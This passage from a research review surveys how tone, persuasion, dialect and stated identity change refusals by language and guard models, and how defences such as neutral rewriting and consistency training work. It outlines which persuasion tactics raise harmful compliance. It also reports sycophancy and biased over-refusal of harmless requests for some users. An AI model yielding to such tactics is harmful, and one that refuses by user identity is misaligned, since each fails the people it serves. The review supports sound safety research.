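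Two of Panda and Rai's results suggest that the content of the requests contributed to their success. Fear and desperation are both unpleasant and usually high in arousal, yet fearful requests succeeded almost three times as often as desperate ones on HarmBench. Free rewrites also worked better than fixed phrasings, and they had more room to imply a purpose. Panda and Rai instead propose that models have learned to associate some tones with legitimate users and that free rewrites sound more like ordinary conversation. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

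Speech allows a cleaner test because a speaker can change tone without changing a word. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated recordings of 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and five emotional ones. Human annotators checked each recording. A fearful voice raised the rate of unsafe replies relative to the neutral voice in five of ten audio-language models, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

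No single emotion drew the most unsafe replies from every model. In five of the six safer models, the highest and lowest rates of unsafe replies across emotions differed by about two percentage points or less. The sixth, MiniCPM-o-2.6, gave unsafe replies to 8.0% of angry requests and 3.1% of sad ones. In the four less safe models, the gap between emotions ranged from 4.7 to 12.5 points. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 6% of the time in both plain and commanding speech, compared with 5% in text.

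These results do not support the idea that fear itself makes models more compliant. But they are limited evidence about written requests, because a model may be less sensitive to emotion in a voice than to emotional words. The models are also old.

Wording can have a much larger effect when it makes a request less direct. Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of 647 harmful requests when they were indirect and 1.9% when they were blunt, according to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026).

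### Praise, persuasion and stress in newer models

Panda and Rai tested models such as Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, all of which now have successors. Work on more recent models has focused mainly on persuasion, which overlaps with tone but also includes arguments and claims about the speaker.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, includes versions of harmful requests in slang, uncommon dialects and technical language. It also includes versions that use five kinds of persuasion, which *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists. Also in 2024, Zeng and colleagues reached attack success rates of up to 92% by building persuasion techniques into harmful requests.

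Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared each persuasive request with a control of similar length, tone and context. All the requests were for help making regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, they had found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that study included an easier request, so comparing the two does not show whether models have become safer.

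Praise, the principle closest to a pleasant tone, raised compliance only from 19% to 26%. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the praise as an attempt at persuasion. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, which relies on consistency with an earlier answer and has little to do with tone.

The controls make this better evidence than Panda and Rai's headline figure, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle and warn that the results depended heavily on the wording. Running more conversations with the same pair would not show whether other forms of praise have the same effect.

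*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that persuasion can also backfire. It tested whether a model is more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. The tactic raised Claude Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 points on one set of requests but lowered it by 13.3 points on another set, drawn from safety benchmarks. The effect depended on what the small request asked for. Across six models, compliance rose by 20.5 points for requests that the study classes as inert and fell by 11.7 points for those it classes as operational.

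Emotional text can affect how a model responds to a harmful request even when the request itself contains no emotion. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) placed stressful, relaxing or neutral passages in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Harmful requests succeeded 2.61% of the time after stressful passages and 1.58% after neutral ones, a relative increase of 65%. Relaxing passages had no significant effect. The increase was significant in five of ten models, but not in GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

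The result is less certain than one would expect from 72,800 replies, because the study used only five stressful passages and two neutral ones, about legislatures and vacuum cleaners. Features of those particular texts could explain part of the difference. The stressful passages were also in the system prompt, which is not the same as the user being distressed.

### Eagerness to please and safety training

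Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, may explain the effects of praise and pressure. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy makes models refuse more harmful requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples. In some versions, they added an internal signal associated with sycophancy during training and removed it afterwards. Because the signal already helped the model produce sycophantic replies, training did not have to change the model's weights as much to produce them.

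In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary training on the same replies. Refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and adding random signals sometimes worked just as well. When the researchers added text urging the model to comply, sycophancy training substantially weakened refusals, and the altered training recovered about 95% of the loss. Eagerness to please may explain some failures under social pressure, but reducing it does not reliably make models refuse direct harmful requests.

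Gaps in safety training are another possible cause. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied formatting styles, such as asking for a list, rather than emotional tone. Nearly all of the 36 models they tested answered harmful requests more often when the requests included such a style. Training a model on one style made it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. Adding a few safety examples in the same style reduced this vulnerability, which suggests that safety data should also include harmful requests with emotional or polite wording.

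### Rewriting requests in a neutral tone

Panda and Rai's defence has GPT-4.1 rewrite each message in a neutral tone before it reaches the chat model. On HarmBench, the rewriting reduced Llama-3.3-70B's attack success rate from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% rate for the requests' original wording. The table gives averages for all sixteen models.

| Dataset | Original wording | Free rewrites in eleven tones | After neutral rewriting |
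|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

Panda and Rai regard the reductions as causal evidence that tone itself drove much of the attacks' success. The JailbreakHub result suggests otherwise. Neutral rewriting brought the success rate far below that of the original prompts, so it must have removed more than the added tone, perhaps including the parts of those prompts meant to get around safeguards. That helps a defence but makes the experiment a poor test of tone. The size of the reduction is also uncertain. If the last column comes from one neutral version of each request, part of the fall is due to replacing eleven attempts with one.

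The defence requires an extra call to a language model for every message, which adds cost and delay. Panda and Rai report results only for harmful requests, so it is unclear whether neutral rewriting would make a model refuse harmless ones more often or answer them less well. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

The best evidence on benign requests is still the test by Miao and colleagues. Restating requests neutrally reduced refusals, but it also made one of the two models answer harmful requests more often. In a conversation about self-harm, rewriting could also remove signs that someone is in danger.

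### Training for the same answer across wordings

Consistency training changes the chat model itself. Developers take a plain request x, which the model already handles well, and a version x̃ that adds something the model should ignore. They then train the model to respond to x̃ as it did to x, so nobody has to write an ideal answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two forms of this training. One teaches the model to write the same reply to x̃ that it originally wrote to x. The other makes its internal states similar by minimising

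average over layers and positions of ‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀ is the state of the original model and h is the state of the model in training. The comparison covers only the words at the end that both prompts share. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to irrelevant cues. They reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on replies was better at preventing harmful answers.

A fixed set of target replies may teach a model to recognise only the kinds of wording in its training data. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore had the model write new replies to x̃ throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only x, then scores each word or word fragment y_t:

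δ_t = log P_model(y_t | earlier words, x̃) − log P_copy(y_t | earlier words, x).

A positive score means that the model assigns the word a higher probability after the altered request than the copy does after the plain one. Training reduces the average difference, so if the copy would refuse the plain request, the model gradually becomes more likely to refuse the altered one.

The new training method lowered attack success in three models from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1% on 100 new harmful requests with role-play and similar framings. The older method, with fixed replies, did almost as well, at 0%, 4% and 0%. The difference was larger when Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model. The attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests against two Qwen3 models trained with the older method, and on 0% and 1% with the new one. However, the paper's figures for the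 older method are inconsistent, with an average attack success rate of 5% in the results and 13% implied by the abstract.

The methods differed in their effects on benign requests. The older method made gpt-oss-20b refuse significantly more of them and reduced its accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability. The new method preserved much more of that ability. All 100 training pairs were harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have satisfied the training objective. Adding harmless pairs would prevent this, because the model would have to keep answering both versions of each request.

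Neither study trained models on changes of emotional tone. Developers would need pairs of calm and emotional requests with the same purpose, covering both harmful and harmless requests. They would also have to leave out pairs in which the emotion should change the answer. This training cannot correct a model that answers the calm version badly, since it would only teach the model to repeat the mistake on the emotional version.

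Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied the same idea to guard models that check chat models' replies. They paraphrased each reply and trained the guard to give all n versions a common safety score p̂, minimising

(1/n) · Σ|p_i − p̂|,

where p_i is the guard's score for version i. Using the average score as the target made guards more consistent, but also more inclined to call everything safe. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a lower target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and a higher one in the opposite case.

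Before training, at least one paraphrase often reversed a guard's verdict. After training, the share of replies with a reversed verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for IBM's Granite Guardian 8B, averaged over replies that the guard had rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. Accuracy on a separate test of safety judgements rose by about two percentage points for both.

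The training paraphrases were supposed to keep the original tone, so a further test with new styles, including legal language and melodrama, is better evidence about tone. Reversals became less common for replies that the guards had confidently rated unsafe. For replies they had confidently rated safe, reversals rose from 6.5% to 10.0% with Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% with Granite Guardian. The two guards had become more likely to flag a harmless reply because of an unfamiliar style.

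## Dialect and declared identity in chat model refusals

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that a chat model refused more often when users said they were Black, but less often when they phrased the request in dialect. According to the paper, dialect cut the odds of refusal by 99.88%. Toxicity classifiers show the opposite pattern, flagging African American English more often than standard American English. The paper's data support the finding about stated identity much better than the one about dialect.

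The study used 2,219 prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, had to respond to each opening in one sentence. Each model received six versions of every prompt. Three included a short biography of the user, a male sales executive who was Black, White or Singaporean. The other three had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English (AAE), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English. The standard English version was the control, but it also represented a White user who had not stated his race. The models gave more than 24,000 responses in total.

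### From odds to refusal rates

Qwen never refused, so the results on refusal come from Gemma alone.

| Version | Refusals out of 2,201 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| Biography: White | 455 | 20.7% |
| Biography: Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| No biography: AAE | 119 | 5.4% |
| No biography: standard English | 100 | 4.5% |
| No biography: Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |

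Overall, Gemma refused 22.8% of requests with a biography and 3.6% of those without one. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) were therefore 87% lower without a biography (0.037 versus 0.295). A simple regression by Haq and Saldías gives almost the same result, 88%.

The figure of 99.88% comes from a regression that also gives each prompt j its own tendency to be refused, u_j:

log(odds of refusal) = β₀ + β · (no biography) + other terms + u_j.

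About two thirds of the prompts had the same outcome in all six versions, so the estimated tendencies varied widely. When prompts differ this much, β must be very large to produce even a moderate change in the overall rate. The 99.88% is the change in odds for a single prompt with a fixed tendency. If it applied to the overall rate, Gemma would have refused about two of the 6,603 requests without a biography, but it refused 237.

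The figure also doesn't compare dialect with standard English, because the requests without a biography include the standard English control. Gemma refused AAE requests slightly more often than that control, but the difference of 19 refusals may be due to chance. Only Singlish clearly reduced refusals. Gemma refused requests without a biography far less often than requests from a user whose biography said they were Black, whether the request was in AAE or standard English.

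The evidence about stated race is stronger. The three biographies differed by one word, and "Black" led to 182 more refusals than "White", or 8.3 percentage points. Haq and Saldías describe this as a 400% increase in the odds, but the raw counts give an increase of 56%.

The refusal rate with the White biography was more than four times that of the control. The biographies also mentioned the user's gender and job, and no version mentioned only gender and job. Race, gender, job or the mere presence of a biography could therefore explain most of the increase.

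### Requests for the full prompt

Of these 1,743 refusals, 98% were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, in which Gemma typically asked for the full prompt or more context. Only 38 were outright blocks, the usual kind of safety refusal, such as a statement that the model could not help. Two people checked 504 responses and found none that the automatic count had wrongly flagged. But they used the same definition of refusal as the count, so their check does not show that Gemma was avoiding a sensitive subject.

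A model can reasonably ask for the rest of a broken-off sentence such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", which Gemma completed in some versions of the prompt but not others. Haq and Saldías reply that the openings were identical in every version, so a real need for more context would not have become more common when the user was Black. This is a good argument that the biography affected Gemma's behaviour, but a weaker one that a safety mechanism was responsible, because a biography could also make a model respond as it would in a normal conversation and treat the fragment as a mistake. One of Gemma's completed answers to the Black sales executive ended by wishing him luck with his sales work.

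The extra question is still a burden if a chatbot asks Black users more often. Haq and Saldías point out that a chatbot may remember a user's identity from an earlier conversation, so the user might not know why its answers changed. They describe the biographies as part of the system prompt, where an application could put such memories, though their published template appears to place the biographies with the request.

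The outright blocks are closer to what people usually mean by a refusal. There were 28 with a biography and 10 without. The White biography accounted for 15 of the 28 and the Black one for seven, so the blocks don't show that Gemma's safety training was especially sensitive to the word "Black".

### Similarity and negativity

Haq and Saldías also compared the answers with the original Wikipedia text. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, so a paraphrase can score well. To measure negativity, they used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text presents a person or group negatively, and subtracted the Wikipedia text's score from the answer's. This adjustment matters because an accurate sentence about a crime or a war may be negative.

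The table compares each version with the corresponding White version, averaged over both models and excluding refusals.

| Comparison | Similarity | Negativity |
|---|---|---|
| Black biography, compared with White biography | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| Singaporean biography, compared with White biography | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| AAE, compared with standard English | −0.003 | +0.006 |
| Singlish, compared with standard English | +0.007 | +0.016 |

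Compared with answers to standard English requests, answers to Singlish requests were slightly more similar to Wikipedia, and answers to AAE requests were slightly less similar. All the differences are small relative to a typical similarity score of about 0.88. Polite additions, such as an offer to say more, can also lower similarity without making the answer less accurate.

Negativity rose by 0.6 percentage points for AAE and 1.6 for Singlish. Haq and Saldías also report that answers about politics and religion became more negative without a biography, but this comparison again combines the dialects with the standard English control.

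The paper gives the example of a former US congressman who went to prison, and describes the answers to dialect requests as blunter. The answers in its appendix do not consistently fit that description. Gemma's answer to the Singlish request did not mention his conviction, but its answer to the request with the White biography said he had served time in prison. The answers also gave conflicting dates for his time in Congress, so neither bluntness nor similarity to Wikipedia guarantees accuracy.

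### What dialect users can expect

These results suggest that Singlish users may get fuller answers and slightly harsher content than standard English users. AAE users may also get slightly harsher content, but the test gives no reason to expect fuller answers for them. Haq and Saldías ask whether softened answers protect people or keep information from them. That depends on the answer, because a true statement about a conviction is useful to someone who asked about it, while a gratuitous insult is not.

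The experiment also used only one instruction in AAE and one in Singlish. A language model helped draft them, and the researchers checked them against linguistic descriptions but not with native speakers. The Wikipedia text that followed was in standard English and did not change with the dialect. Repeating one instruction 2,201 times gives a precise estimate for that wording, not for the dialect. The Singlish instruction, for example, asks for a "short sentence answer", which may have made the task clearer. The AAE instruction is casual and uses slang, so any effect could come from informality.

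All the tasks were harmless sentence completions. Haq and Saldías call the effect a "dialect jailbreak", but answering a harmless request does not bypass a safeguard. They did not test whether dialect makes models answer harmful requests.

Haq and Saldías also tested the models without a separate guard model or toxicity classifier. A commercial service might use one, which could block an AAE message before it reached the chat model. Their results therefore don't contradict the findings on toxicity classifiers, since a classifier can penalise AAE even if the chat model treats it like standard English.

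### User biographies and GPT-3.5

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) had already found, in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, that GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, changed its refusals in response to user biographies. They had the model write five biographies for each of several groups of users, then put these in front of political requests and requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. In all, they sent more than 225,000 requests.

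Political identity had the clearest effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-leaning requests from liberal users and 44% from conservatives. It refused 40% of left-leaning requests from liberals and 68% from conservatives. The model was more willing to argue for positions the user probably already held. Political identity did not significantly affect refusals of requests for restricted information.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the model treated other groups as if they had political views. For each user q, they made a list r_q of refusal rates, one for every request. They compared this list with the average lists for conservatives (r_C) and liberals (r_L), using the correlation ρ:

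guardrail conservatism = average over q of [ρ(r_q, r_C) − ρ(r_q, r_L)].

A higher value means the model treated the group more like declared conservatives. White users scored higher than Black users, men higher than women, and older users higher than younger ones, in line with American voting patterns. Fans of football teams with more conservative supporters also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42.

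The demographic results are less certain. Asian American users received the most refusals for every type of request, and women received more than men when they asked for restricted information. But each group had only five biographies, which included many details besides race or gender. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same race, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so some apparent effects of identity could come from other details. The researchers also kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, which makes the model look more sensitive to who the user is than it would be in ordinary use.

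When users introduced themselves, Gemma refused more often overall, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 used fewer stock refusal phrases and more often redirected the conversation politely. Counting only stock phrases would have made it seem that introductions made GPT-3.5 more helpful.

Li and colleagues did not test dialect, which they said might produce stronger or weaker effects. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 has had many successors. The identity of a request's target, not only the user's, can also affect refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy (2026), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models refused to generate harmful content about some groups more often than others.

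### How much persona, model and task explain

Haq and Saldías would have found no refusals if they had tested only Qwen. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how much such choices affect refusals. They tested 16 open models with 15 personas, nine prompt wordings and three harmless tasks: working out whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they randomly sampled about 127,000 prompts for each model.

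The models had to predict how a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim person, would judge a text. The persona did not describe the user, so a model might refuse in order to avoid generalising about a group, which is different from refusing a Black user.

To compare the influence of each factor X, the researchers calculated how far the refusal rate moves, on average, when X is known:

average over x of |P(refusal | X = x) − P(refusal)|.

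They then scaled the result to between 0 and 1. The choice of model mattered most, followed by task, persona and prompt wording. In unscaled terms, the reported refusal rates imply an average shift of about 9 percentage points for model, 5 for task and 2 for persona.

Much of the effect of model choice on refusals comes from two versions of Llama 2, released in 2023. The larger one refused 87.4% of the offensiveness prompts, while Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Across all models, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logical task.

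A small average effect can hide large effects in particular models. Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Across models and tasks, refusals were most common for the Black persona (14.7%), followed by the White persona (12.3%), and least common for the able-bodied persona (4.2%). Haq and Saldías likewise found more refusals than in the control when either race was named, with the highest rate for "Black".

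Prompt wording could also determine whether a model refused, although it came last in the ranking. Virtually all of Gemma2-9B's refusals on the offensiveness task came from prompts that let it answer freely, and it almost never refused when told to reply only with a label. Some of these refusals may be counting errors, because the automatic rule counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, even though this could be a legitimate answer to a question about how someone would classify a text.

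Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas. Their results are a good reason not to generalise from Gemma-3-12B to other chat models, but they don't rule out a substantial racial difference in one widely used model.

### AAE in training text

Even if a chat model rarely refuses AAE, its developers may have disadvantaged the dialect earlier, when they chose the model's training text. Language models first learn from huge collections of mostly web text, which developers filter automatically to remove pages that seem offensive or badly written. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 such collections for AAE. It made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of them, and even less in one limited to educational pages.

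C4, a collection used to train Google's T5 model, exists in versions with and without a banned-word filter. Comparing them shows that the filter removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those classified as African American English (from 447,032 to 280,604).

These figures depend on the dialect model by Blodgett and colleagues, which does not work well on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the C4 texts it had classified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of texts to which the model gave a 0.5 to 0.6 probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

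This also weakens the study's best-known result. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters on texts that the dialect model had classified as AAE or white-aligned English with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen gave the AAE texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be discarded. But if these texts resembled the ones in C4, most were not recognisably AAE. The comparison also used average scores, so it does not show how many documents each filter would remove at a given threshold.

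Switching off the filters would create other problems. The annotators thought that 51% of the filtered C4 texts with features of AAE were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The annotators also judged that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed about which ones. Training on more text like this could teach a model a caricature of AAE.

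Haq and Saldías suggest that the shortage of AAE in training text forces safety training to rely on superficial cues. That is plausible, but neither study tests it. To test it, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how their training text was filtered, then compare their refusals.

### Reward models and dialect

AAE can also be at a disadvantage later in training, when reward models score a chat model's answers. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules to convert the prompts and answers to AAE, then checked whether the reward models still preferred the better answer. All 17 became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

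Some of the errors involved refusals. When asked in standard English where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model preferred an answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet. When asked in AAE, it preferred a flat refusal. Another made the opposite mistake when someone asked for their partner's phone PIN, preferring a refusal when the request was in standard English but an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in AAE. These are selected examples, and Mire and colleagues did not train a chat model with the reward models, so the errors do not show whether such training would make a chat model refuse AAE users more or less often overall.

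The evidence that reward models penalise AAE itself is mixed. All 17 models scored the answers converted to AAE lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, nine models scored the AAE version significantly higher, six scored the standard English version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The rule-based conversion may have introduced unnatural spellings that the models penalised, but the human texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

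The reward models' preference for answering AAE prompts in standard English could teach a chat model to avoid writing in the dialect, but would not necessarily make the model refuse people who use it. Some users may even welcome a model that avoids AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.
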